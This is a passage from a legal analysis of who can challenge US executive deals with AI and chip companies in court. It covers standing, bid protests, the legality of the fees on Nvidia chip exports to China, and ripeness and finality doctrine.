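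Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, asked why officials would fight to keep rules that had no effect. California itself had estimated that the rules would cut demand for petrol by more than $1 billion in 2020, rising to more than $10 billion in 2030. Five carmakers that joined the case on the EPA's side had predicted that competitors would sell more petrol cars without the rules. The fuel producers needed to show only that they would probably earn at least one dollar more without the rules.

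The majority also declined to require affidavits from carmakers. Requiring them would have made an outsider's right to sue depend on whether a regulated company was willing to "publicly oppose (and possibly antagonize) the government regulator". This is the most useful part of the decision for anyone challenging an AI deal, because a company that has just signed one will rarely testify against it.

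An outsider still has much to prove after *Diamond*. The carmakers in that case were under government orders, and more electric cars obviously mean less petrol use. An AI developer could have refused to make its pledge, so it is harder to predict what the developer would do without it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, would have sent the case back because the D.C. Circuit had misunderstood how long one of the rules would last. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had relied on common sense to find an industry injured, which the Court had refused to do for poorer plaintiffs. In *Warth v. Seldin* (1975), people on low incomes challenged zoning rules that kept cheap housing out of a suburb, and the Court wanted evidence of specific homes they could have afforded. Jackson has a point, because a chipmaker can show a judge its sales figures, while a person exposed to a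 badly tested model has no similar evidence.

### Common kinds of outsider

Some kinds of injury come up often enough that courts have settled ways of handling them:

- Competitors have standing when the government gives a rival an advantage that will probably cost them business. A chip manufacturer could use this rule if officials, now that the government owns part of Intel, steered orders to Intel.
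- Customers have standing when government action raises the price of a product or keeps it from them. One example would be a cybersecurity company that wanted early access to a new model but missed out because officials had helped to choose the "trusted partners" under the June order.
- An association can sue for its members if at least one of them could sue, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. A union of federal workers could meet this test if an agency's contract for an AI system was about to cost a member their job.
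- People who were denied a procedure that the law requires need not prove that it would have changed the decision, but they must have a concrete interest at stake. A family living beside a planned AI data centre on federal land could sue if the agency skipped a required environmental review.

A plaintiff suing under the APA must also have an interest that the statute arguably protects or regulates. Courts apply this "zone of interests" test generously, but it can exclude a business that has lost money if the statute was written for an unrelated purpose.

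### Columbia and the University of California

Two university funding cases are similar in structure to an AI deal. In each, the government pressured an institution that didn't sue, but unions representing its staff did.

In March 2025 federal agencies cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, saying it had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. On 13 March they sent Columbia a list of nine steps to take before they would negotiate over its remaining funding. Eight days later Columbia announced 18 changes, many of which matched the agencies' demands. The American Association of University Professors and the American Federation of Teachers sued the government, asking a court in New York to restore the money and block further cuts.

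In June 2025, Judge Mary Kay Vyskocil dismissed *American Association of University Professors v. United States Department of Justice* because the unions that sued lacked standing. Federal agencies had awarded the disputed grants to Columbia, which was "conspicuously absent" from the case. Some professors had lost research funding, but Columbia had promised to cover salaries for the time being. If it chose not to pay for other work, Vyskocil thought the professors' dispute was with Columbia. She also treated their fear of speaking freely as subjective, which is not enough for standing.

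The unions might have overcome those points with better evidence of financial loss, but causation was a more serious problem. In a separate case brought by students, Columbia's lawyers had said that all 18 changes had been under development for many months and that the government's letter affected only the timing. Columbia had also rejected some demands. It kept its student disciplinary board, and it appointed an official to review its Middle East programmes instead of placing a department under outside control. Vyskocil concluded that Columbia's independent judgment broke the causal chain. An AI company could protect a deal in the same way by saying it had already planned the agreed measures.

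The University of California (UC) had not agreed to anything when its staff sued. In July 2025 the Justice Department accused its Los Angeles campus of mishandling antisemitism during student protests, and within 72 hours three agencies froze $584 million in research funding. In August the department offered to restore the money in return for $1.2 billion and changes to the university's policies on protest, diversity and gender. Unions and associations representing more than 100,000 employees, academics and students sued in September.

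The case, *American Association of University Professors v. Trump* (2025), went to Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who later heard Anthropic's claims there. The government argued mainly that UC might reject the offer, so any harm was speculative. Lin disagreed and granted an injunction on 14 November. Staff had already stopped teaching or researching subjects they feared would provoke more cuts, and UC had dropped projects for the same reason. Officials had also announced their aims. Leo Terrell, who led the government's antisemitism task force, had complained that the left had "hijacked" the academic system and said, "We're going to bankrupt these universities." Lin therefore found that the staff's self-censorship was a predictable and intended effect of the government's conduct, and UC did not have to be a party to the case.

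Timing was probably the most important difference. Columbia had already made decisions that the government could describe as Columbia's own, whereas UC had not answered the offer. The California plaintiffs also filed 74 declarations, which the government did not rebut, while in New York the government could quote Columbia. Vyskocil saw the case largely as a demand for money owed to someone else, and Lin concentrated on the staff's own speech. But the two judges also took very different views of a similar federal campaign, and another judge might have decided either case the other way.

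Neither case produced an appeals court ruling on standing. Columbia reached a formal agreement with the government on 23 July 2025, while the unions' appeal was pending. It agreed to pay $221 million and hand over detailed admissions data (Higher Ed Dive, 2026), and recovered most of its funding. The unions at first argued that the agreement had made their injuries worse. In March 2026 they gave up their remaining claims, and lawyers for both sides asked the appeals court to end the case and cancel Vyskocil's ruling (Murray and Rovner, 2026, *Stipulation to Dismiss Appeal and Joint Motion to Vacate District Court Decision*).

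In *American Association of University Professors v. United States Department of Justice* (2026), unions sued over the government's treatment of Columbia, but a deal between the government and Columbia removed most of what they were suing for. In May, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit voted two to one to set aside the ruling against the unions, leaving the standing question for a future case. Judge Steven Menashi, dissenting, thought the ruling should stand because the unions had ended the dispute by choosing to drop their claims. A new agreement with an AI company could end an outsider's case in the same way.

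In California, the government appealed in January 2026 and dropped the appeal a month later, after the unions agreed to a narrower injunction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *American Association of University Professors v. Trump*, the revised order allows the government to settle civil rights investigations with UC as long as it follows the procedures in the civil rights statutes and seeks only the remedies they allow.

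A related case shows how a more direct loss can help outsiders sue. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that individual UC researchers had sued over the cancellation of grants for projects they led, and that the university had not joined them. The researchers won an injunction, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in May 2026. The government then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) raises a question about free speech, not standing. An outsider to an AI deal who can point to a cancelled project or a lost payment should try to build the case around that loss.

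### Who can protest a government contract

Procurement has its own, narrower rule. A company can file a bid protest over a federal contract award in the Court of Federal Claims only if it is an "interested party". The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, has long read this to mean an actual or prospective bidder whose direct economic interest the award would affect. A losing bidder must normally show that it had a substantial chance of winning.

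*Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025) concerned whether other suppliers could qualify. Percipient sells software that uses AI to search images for people and objects. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the military and intelligence services, gave a large contract to another company, CACI. Percipient had not bid because it could do only part of the work. It later complained that the agency and CACI were developing new software without giving existing commercial products, such as its own, the consideration that federal law requires.

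A three-judge panel allowed the case to proceed in 2024, partly because it doubted that anyone else would enforce the law's preference for commercial products. The full Federal Circuit reversed that decision in August 2025, holding that the bidder requirement applies to every kind of bid protest, including one that alleges a breach of procurement law after the award. Percipient wanted to be a subcontractor, so it did not qualify, however strong its complaint was.

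After *Percipient*, a civil liberties group cannot protest OpenAI's Pentagon contract. A competitor such as Google might qualify if it had been ready to bid, but it has little reason to complain that the terms protect the public too weakly and would more likely argue that it should have won. If the contract is an "other transaction" agreement, the competitor also faces a dispute over whether the Court of Federal Claims can hear the protest.

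### Why worry about AI risk is not enough

A citizen who fears that a lax deal will lead to a catastrophe normally cannot show injury, the first requirement, even if the fear is reasonable, because courts require harm that has happened or is imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts, and some spent money to avoid it. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because interception was not "certainly impending" and they could not create an injury by paying to avoid a speculative one.

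Citizens cannot sue based only on their interest in lawful government, because everyone shares it. Since *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), the Supreme Court has also generally refused to let federal taxpayers challenge public spending, so a taxpayer cannot sue merely because the government bought Intel shares. States can sometimes establish standing more easily.

A risk can count as an injury if a plaintiff can put a credible number on it. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Its expert estimated that the exemptions would cause skin cancer in roughly one person in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably develop it, and the D.C. Circuit found this enough. A year later, in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*,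 the same court said a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm.

An AI safety group would struggle to produce a comparable estimate. Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the group would have to show how much of that probability came from one deal. Anthropic's warning in its draft prospectus that AI could threaten humanity would help show that the danger is serious, but not how much a stricter agreement would have reduced it. The group would do better to find a member with an ordinary, provable loss, even if that loss had little to do with why the group wanted to sue.

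### The argument over strict standing rules

Scalia defended strict standing rules in a law review article, *The Doctrine of Standing as an Essential Element of the Separation of Powers* (1983), nine years before he wrote *Lujan*. He argued that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority. When an agency fails to enforce a law that benefits the public at large, the public can protect itself through elections. Scalia accepted that some statutes would go unenforced as a result, and he approved because this let the government adjust old laws to current opinion.

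Cass Sunstein replied in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992) that the Constitution's text and history don't support such an injury requirement. English and early American courts heard cases brought by people with no personal stake and by paid informers, and a whistleblower can still sue on the government's behalf because the government assigns them part of its claim. Sunstein argued that courts should ask whether the law gives the plaintiff a right to sue, which is largely for Congress to decide. He also objected that strict rules favour regulated companies over the people regulation is meant to protect.

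Scalia's argument is stronger for lax deals than for unlawful ones. Whether to demand tougher audits from AI companies is a political choice, and if anyone could sue over it, people who think the testing is too strict could delay it in court as easily as people who think it is too weak. But a President who collects money without authority is taking a power that belongs to Congress, and voters may not learn enough about a secret agreement to punish anyone for it. Strict limits on who can sue also do less damage when the regulated company is willing to sue, but companies that agree to these deals usually aren't.

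The Supreme Court has not accepted that last point as a reason to relax the test. In *Alliance* it repeated that a plaintiff does not gain standing just because no one else can sue. Congress also cannot simply adopt Sunstein's solution, because the Court held in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered concrete harm even when a statute gives them a right to sue.

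## Who could challenge the payments on AI chip sales to China?

The payments on chip sales are probably the easiest executive AI deal to challenge in court. They conflict with an act of Congress and arguably with two parts of the Constitution, and Nvidia's top lawyer thinks the first version was illegal. Several outside companies could also plausibly use their sales figures to show an injury. But most of them would need a court to cancel the licences as well as the payments, and nearly all have a commercial reason not to sue.

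### How the terms changed

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall within earlier export limits. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory it could no longer sell. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308 chip. In July officials promised to issue the licences, and in August Trump announced the government would take 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. He said he wanted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, to "pay us as a country something".

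Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, told House investigators under oath on 2 December 2026 that the company never paid the government 15 percent of its H20 sales, according to *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026). Officials had said they expected the money, but Teter said there was "no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing" requiring it. The sum would have been small anyway, because Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million. Teter spoke only for Nvidia, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had said in December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay.

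That month Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to "approved customers" in China for a 25 percent surcharge, Bloomberg Law reported in *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Teter recalled Trump asking how surcharges of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent would affect the business. Huang answered that 25 percent would make the sales unviable, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026).

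Two documents put the new terms into effect in January 2026. The first was a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), officials began to judge each licence application for the H200 and similar chips separately instead of presuming they would refuse it. The change covers only chips exported from the United States, and an independent American laboratory must first test a sample of every shipment. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number of the same chips sold for use in the United States.

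The second document was Proclamation 11002, which Trump signed on 14 January and the government published as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). It puts a 25 percent duty on imports of these chips but exempts those for American data centres, research, startups, consumer products and public bodies. It also rules out drawback, the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China must first be shipped to the United States for testing, and it incurs the duty on arrival there.

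Few chips reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that the quantity was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing was also limiting imports. It let the first deliveries through in August under its own case-by-case licences, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

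Sales then rose sharply and stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A 25 percent duty on that amount would be $600 million, but the actual duty may be lower because customs officers value goods at import. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the day before, the administration had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely.

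### The ban on licence fees

BIS issues licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which says that "no fee may be charged" in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application (50 U.S.C. 4815(c)). *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) makes the fullest argument that the payments break this rule. Vivian Dong, a former litigator who works for the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues that a share of licensed sales is a fee whatever officials call it. Teter cited the same provision to House investigators as a reason for not paying.

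The government could reply that the provision covers only fees for processing an application, and that a revenue share falls due later, once BIS has granted the licence and the company has sold some chips. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would mean that Congress barred BIS from charging even $50 to read an application but let it charge billions to approve one.

The H200 duty is harder to fit under the provision. Customs officers collect it under a different statute, whether or not the importer has applied for an export licence. The proclamation never mentions the BIS rule, although the two cover overlapping chips, as the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent points out in *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. Dong regards the separation as a formality, since the government has only moved collection from the licensing office to customs.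 That fairly describes how the scheme works, but a judge who reads the provision literally may still find no fee "in connection with" an application.

### Congress's power to tax

The Constitution gives Congress the power to impose taxes and duties. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court distinguished a fee, which pays for a service to the person charged, from a tax, which raises money for the public. Reviewing a licence application costs BIS far less than 15 percent of the sales the licence permits, so Dong treats the payment as a tax that Congress never authorised.

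The Supreme Court strengthened this argument three weeks after Dong's article appeared. *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) concerned tariffs that Trump imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" imports and exports in an emergency. The Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that the opposite reading would let the President tax exports, which the Constitution forbids. ECRA also gives officials power to regulate exports, so BIS would struggle to argue that it lets them charge for exports.

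Officials might answer that the 15 percent payment was not a tax because it was voluntary. The Treasury may accept gifts, but a company that pays to get a licence is not making a gift. A company's consent also cannot give the President a power that belongs to Congress.

Trump can cite a statute for the H200 duty, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President "adjust" imports that threaten national security. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed President Gerald Ford to use it to charge fees on imported oil. *Learning Resources* left that decision in place.

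Dong objects that this duty does not really adjust imports. The proclamation identifies the danger as American dependence on foreign chips but exempts almost every chip that Americans will use. The duty therefore falls mainly on chips bound for China, which enter the country only because BIS requires them to be tested in the United States. According to the proclamation, however, the duty encourages domestic manufacturing and spares imports that help build the American supply chain.

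The government's reasoning looks circular, but it may hold up in court. In section 232 cases, courts generally ask whether the President clearly misread the statute, broke an important procedural rule or exceeded the power Congress gave him. They don't reconsider whether the imports threaten national security. In *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld Trump's decision to double the tariff on Turkish steel, and read the statute as giving Presidents considerable room to change their earlier decisions.

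### Taxes on exports

The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. Even Congress cannot authorise such a tax, so section 232 is no defence if the clause applies.

The leading modern case is *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998). Congress had charged shippers 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo to pay for maintaining harbours. The government called this a user fee, which the Export Clause permits. The Supreme Court unanimously held that it was not a user fee for exports, because a fee has to match the service fairly closely and the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbour. A charge of 15 or 25 percent of a chip's value easily fails that test.

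The government's better reply is that neither charge applies to an export from a state. Nvidia could ship H20 chips to China straight from Taiwan. Dong concedes that some cases limit the Export Clause to goods leaving American soil, and that the Supreme Court has not settled the point. The H200 does leave American soil, but the duty applies when the chip enters the United States.

Dong answers that courts look at substance. In *Thames & Mersey Marine Insurance v. United States* (1915), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on insurance policies for export voyages, because taxing the insurance amounted to taxing the export. The duty on the H200 likewise falls on a step required to export it.

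The counterargument is that countries have long charged duty on goods that merchants later sent elsewhere, and American law refunds it only where Congress or the President allows. Trump's steel tariffs also ruled out refunds. If the lack of a refund were enough to turn an import duty into an export tax, many ordinary tariffs would be open to the same challenge. The H200 is different because the government itself requires the chips to pass through the United States on their way to China. That makes the Export Clause a serious objection to the 25 percent duty, but no court has faced quite this arrangement, so the result is hard to predict.

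### Getting a court to hear the claim

ECRA let BIS issue its January rule without first asking for public comment, and the same section exempts BIS's export control work from the APA's provisions on judicial review. A challenger therefore cannot argue merely that a licence was arbitrary. One alternative is an ultra vires claim, which courts allow when no statute provides for review.

The Supreme Court narrowed these claims in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). The commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in western Texas. The state and a local landowner objected, but the law allowed only parties to the licensing proceeding to seek review, and neither qualified. They argued that a court could hear them anyway because the commission had no power to issue the licence. The Court rejected this argument six to three. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called an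 ultra vires claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt. He wrote that the agency must have defied a specific prohibition in a statute, not just misread the law.

Earlier challenges to BIS had failed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company argued that BIS could not restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour, and the D.C. Circuit found no clear statutory command against doing so. Dong's case is stronger because "no fee may be charged" is a highly specific prohibition. The argument works well against the 15 percent payment but less well against the duty, because the challenger must first persuade the judge to treat a customs charge as a licence fee.

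Kavanaugh also wrote that an ultra vires claim fails if Congress has closed off every other form of review. The government would probably argue that ECRA does this. But the act removes review under the APA and does not mention other kinds, so the argument is weaker here than in the Texas case.

A challenger could also bring constitutional claims based on the taxing power and the Export Clause. The challenger could cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a suit by a dismissed Central Intelligence Agency employee, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat constitutional claims as barred unless Congress had clearly said so. The government would cite *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), which held that an official who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. *Dalton* might weaken the taxing power argument, but the Export Clause is an independent constitutional ban.

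None of this protects the January duty, because it rests on trade law, not ECRA. Any challenge belongs in the Court of International Trade in New York, which has exclusive jurisdiction over tariff disputes. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of the case brought by the company of that name because it had sued in a district court instead. Other importers sued in the trade court and won.

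### Rivals need the licence to fall, buyers only the fee

Some of Dong's possible plaintiffs are harmed by the payments, and others by the chip sales themselves. A ruling that struck down the payments but still allowed the sales would help only the first group. Similarly, if a judge struck out the café's payment of a tenth of its revenue but left the late permit in place, the owner would be happy but the neighbour still couldn't sleep.

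Take an H200 that enters the United States at a value of $30,000. The duty is $7,500, and if Nvidia passes all of it on, a Chinese buyer pays $37,500. A Chinese chipmaker offers equivalent computing power for $35,000 and wins the order. If a court now cancels the duty alone, the H200 costs $30,000. The buyer saves $5,000 on its best previous offer, and the chipmaker loses the sale by winning the lawsuit. If the court cancels the licence as well, the chipmaker has no American competitor and the buyer loses the option of an H200. (The prices are invented, and Nvidia might absorb part of the duty, but the conflict of interest would remain.)

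| Possible plaintiff | Claimed injury | What has to fall | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chipmakers, such as Huawei and Cambricon | Sales lost to Nvidia | Licence | Beijing already restricts H200 imports |
| Cloud companies with Chinese customers, such as Amazon and Oracle | Customers buy chips instead of renting them | Licence | Showing that customers left, or soon will |
| Server makers and resellers in China, such as Lenovo | Competition from Nvidia's complete systems | Licence | They may profit from selling H200 servers |
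| AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Stronger Chinese competitors | Licence | A long chain from chips to lost business |
| Chip buyers outside China, and other companies that use TSMC's factories | Higher prices or delays | Licence | Safeguards in the BIS rule |
| Chinese buyers, such as Alibaba and ByteDance | A higher price | Fee | They want the chips more than the refund |

Dong adds trade associations and states that lose corporate tax when the payments reduce Nvidia's profits.

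The Chinese chipmakers are the most directly injured, since they sell to the same customers. The cloud companies' claim is less obvious but still credible. Dong cites a D.C. Circuit decision that let oil companies challenge a rule helping biofuel producers, which shows that competitors need not sell the same product. Chinese buyers could cite *General Motors v. Tracy* (1997), in which the Supreme Court let a customer challenge a tax on its suppliers because the customer bore the cost.

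American chip buyers have a weaker case than Dong's article suggests. The BIS rule makes exporters certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. A buyer would have to show that Nvidia's certification was wrong, and Nvidia would hold most of the evidence.

Every plaintiff who needs a court to strike down the licence must also show that it was connected to the payment. Dong relies on Trump's statements, which suggest he would not have allowed the sales without getting something in return. Teter's testimony complicates this argument for the H20, because Nvidia shipped some without paying, so payment cannot have been a strict condition. The testimony helps the challengers on the H200, because Teter said the administration wanted more money for the Treasury from those sales, as Evans (2026)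 reports in *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*.

### What would happen to the licence

When a court finds one part of a government decision unlawful, it usually asks whether the rest can work without that part and whether officials would have adopted the rest alone. In *K Mart v. Cartier* (1988), for example, the Supreme Court removed one provision of a customs regulation and kept the remainder.

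On that approach, the H200 licences would probably survive. The BIS rule has its own conditions on testing, security and supply, and contains no fee. The proclamation says that if any part of it is invalid, the rest should stand. A court could cancel the duty, order refunds and leave every licence in force. The trade court would be especially likely to leave the licences alone, because it deals with imports and does not supervise export licences.

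A rival would have to argue in a district court that the licence and the payment were one bargain, so neither is valid without the other. If the judge agreed, it would not matter much that BIS might issue the same licence again without a fee. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters challenge an agency's decision even though the agency might lawfully reach the same result again. The difficult step is proving that there was one bargain, because the written rules treat the licence and the payment separately.

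If a court cancelled only the duty, Trump could tell BIS to stop granting licences, and buyers who can now get the chips at a high price would not be able to get them at all.

### Why the injured companies may stay quiet

Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff, but it helped write the terms. Teter testified that he worked on the H200 licence conditions at Kessler's request. He sent drafts to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, collected their edits and passed them to officials. Those companies would find it awkward to attack an arrangement they helped shape. Nvidia could also refuse to pay the 15 percent, which was cheaper than suing. That doesn't work with a customs duty, because an importer that refuses to pay may not get its goods.

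Huawei would be an unpopular plaintiff in an American court, and a lawsuit would expose its sales records to the US government, which has sanctioned it. Beijing's import limits already help Chinese chipmakers more than a judgment would. Baidu both designs and buys chips, so a ruling could help or hurt it.

American cloud companies and AI developers have reasons not to sue. They depend on Nvidia for scarce chips, and Nvidia has invested in several of the developers. They also want government contracts and the goodwill of the officials who test their models. Anthropic is the most likely exception, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly condemned chip sales to China and the company has already sued the administration once. It would still need to show that it had lost business because of particular chips, or soon would. Trade associations are also constrained, since the Semiconductor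 Industry Association would be attacking a deal that its members Nvidia and AMD had accepted.

Dong ended the January article by saying that someone needed to take the case to court. Press coverage of Teter's testimony in December mentions no lawsuit over the payments, although a small importer's claim in the trade court could easily go unnoticed. Many parties have challenged Trump's general tariffs. In August 2026, 25 states sued over his latest set, and a group of small businesses had already done so, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026). Those tariffs fall on thousands of importers who got nothing in return, while the chip duty falls on a few companies that would rather pay than lose the Chinese market.

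### The White House records in Houston

A criminal case nearly exposed how officials made the chip deals. Prosecutors in Houston had brought charges over the smuggling of Nvidia chips, and Judge Kenneth Hoyt of the Southern District of Texas told the Justice Department to produce internal records of the dealmaking that let Nvidia sell to vetted Chinese customers. On 15 June 2026 he withdrew the demand in one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He accepted that prosecutors had met their duty to disclose evidence without handing over unpublished White House communications on China policy.

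A defendant in a criminal case does not need standing, because the government has brought the defendant to court. The defence can demand evidence that might help it. Records showing that officials cared more about revenue than security could help a defendant dispute how dangerous the exports were. But even full disclosure would not have produced a ruling on the payments, because a smuggler is charged with exporting without a licence, and that charge does not depend on what Nvidia agreed to pay for one.

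Congress had more success than the Houston defence. Before Teter's interview, the White House sent his lawyers a letter with an instruction about executive privilege, the President's claim to keep internal communications confidential. Teter told investigators that he hadn't read the letter and that it hadn't restricted his answers.

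## When is a deal too early or too late to challenge?

A plaintiff with a real injury can still lose by suing at the wrong time. Judges dismiss cases about decisions that officials haven't finished making, and some statutes allow only a few months to sue once officials have decided. Both limits are hard to apply to executive AI deals, because the government tends to announce them in stages and publishes few of the terms.

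### Ripeness

The modern test for whether a lawsuit comes too early is from *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967). The Food and Drug Administration had told drug makers to print a medicine's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label or in an advertisement. Thirty-seven companies sued before the agency had punished anyone. The Supreme Court asked whether the issue was fit for a judge to decide and whether delay would cause the companies hardship. It let the case go ahead because the dispute was about what a statute meant, which waiting would not make clearer, and because the companies had to either reprint their labels straight away, at considerable cost, or risk prosecution.

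On the same day, in *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, the Court ruled that cosmetics makers had sued too early over a rule that let the agency stop certifying a company's colour additives if the company turned inspectors away. Nobody yet knew when or why inspectors would demand entry, and a company that refused them could go to court after losing its certification.

*National Park Hospitality Association v. Department of the Interior* (2003) involved businesses much like the café in the park. The National Park Service had declared that the shops, restaurants and hotels in its parks were not covered by a law giving government contractors a favourable way to settle disputes. Their trade association sued, and the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the case was not ripe, because the declaration did not require the businesses to do anything and any of them could contest it once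 they had an actual dispute. The association argued that its members needed to know their rights before they could decide how much to bid for a contract. The Court replied that almost any business could say the same, and that accepting the argument would lead to judges giving legal advice.

A civil liberties group that asked a court what "intentionally" means in OpenAI's Pentagon contract would face the objection that it had sued too early. A judge would probably want to wait until the military had used the system in a way the parties disagreed about, even though the public might never hear of that use.

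### Final agency action

Under the APA, a challenger usually needs a final agency action and a ripe dispute. *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which ranchers challenged a wildlife report, set the test for final action. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a draft or a recommendation does not count. It must also settle someone's rights or duties, or have other legal consequences. The report met this test because an agency that followed its terms was protected from liability for harming two endangered species of fish.

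A decision can be final because it offers legal protection. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a peat-mining company challenged a finding that its land contained federally protected waters. The opposite finding would have protected the company from lawsuits by two agencies for five years. The Supreme Court held that being denied that protection was a legal consequence.

Practical influence is usually not enough to make an agency's action final. In 1998 federal regulators wrote to carmakers explaining when a recall could cover only some states, for example because road salt was corroding a part. A safety group objected that the law required nationwide recalls. In *Center for Auto Safety v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that the guidelines were not final because carmakers were legally free to ignore them, even though the companies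 had been following them. The case is one of the closest precedents for a challenge to a lax AI deal, since an outsider was complaining that voluntary terms were too weak, while the companies were happy with them.

The same court has disregarded a document's disclaimer when officials treated the document as binding. *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000) concerned guidance on monitoring air pollution that ended with a statement that it was not final and created no enforceable rights. The D.C. Circuit reviewed it anyway, because the agency expected its own staff and state officials to apply it when they issued permits. The disclaimer in the June 2026 order on AI testing might also fail to prevent review if officials made companies wait for approval before releasing a model. But a challenger would need evidence of that, and the framework is secret.

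### When the President makes the decision

After the 1990 census, the Commerce Department counted federal employees stationed abroad as residents of their home states. Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives to Washington State and sued. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that it could not review either the Commerce Secretary's report or the President's action under the APA. The report was not final, because the President could still have ordered changes before sending the figures to Congress. The President's action was final, but the APA only allows review of actions by an "agency". The APA doesn't mention the President, and the Court would not assume that Congress had meant to include a separate branch.

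Massachusetts could still argue that the count was unconstitutional, although it lost that argument too. A challenger can often also sue the officials who carry out a President's decision. In 1995 President Bill Clinton barred large federal contractors from permanently replacing striking workers, and the Labor Secretary issued regulations to enforce the order. The D.C. Circuit struck down the regulations in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) because they conflicted with federal labour law. *Franklin* is a bigger obstacle when the President signs a deal and no agency has to act afterwards.

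### Why a voluntary pledge probably escapes review

Suppose an AI safety group sues over the Joint Commitment in January 2027, arguing that officials had no good reason to accept such weak audits. The companies will have only just hired their auditors, so a judge would have little evidence of how the audits work. The group could not show the kind of hardship the drug makers faced, because the pledge does not require it to change anything it does. The pledge also fails the second part of the *Bennett* test, because a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The group would face another obstacle because the President signed the pledge himself.

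The group might try suing the Super Intelligence Force, which oversees the pledge, but that body may not be an agency either. President Ronald Reagan set up a similar group of senior officials, led by Vice President George H. W. Bush, to review regulations. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that Reagan's group had no substantial authority independent of the President, and so was not an agency even under the Freedom of Information Act, which defines agencies more broadly than the APA does. The departments whose leaders sit on the Super Intelligence Force are agencies, but they would have to take a final action of their own.

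That could happen if officials attached consequences to the pledge. If the Commerce Department refused a company an export licence because the company had not signed, the refusal would be a completed decision with an obvious legal effect. The company would have to rely on constitutional or ultra vires claims, because Congress exempted export controls from APA review. If an agency rejected a bid because the bidder had no external auditor, the bidder could file a bid protest.

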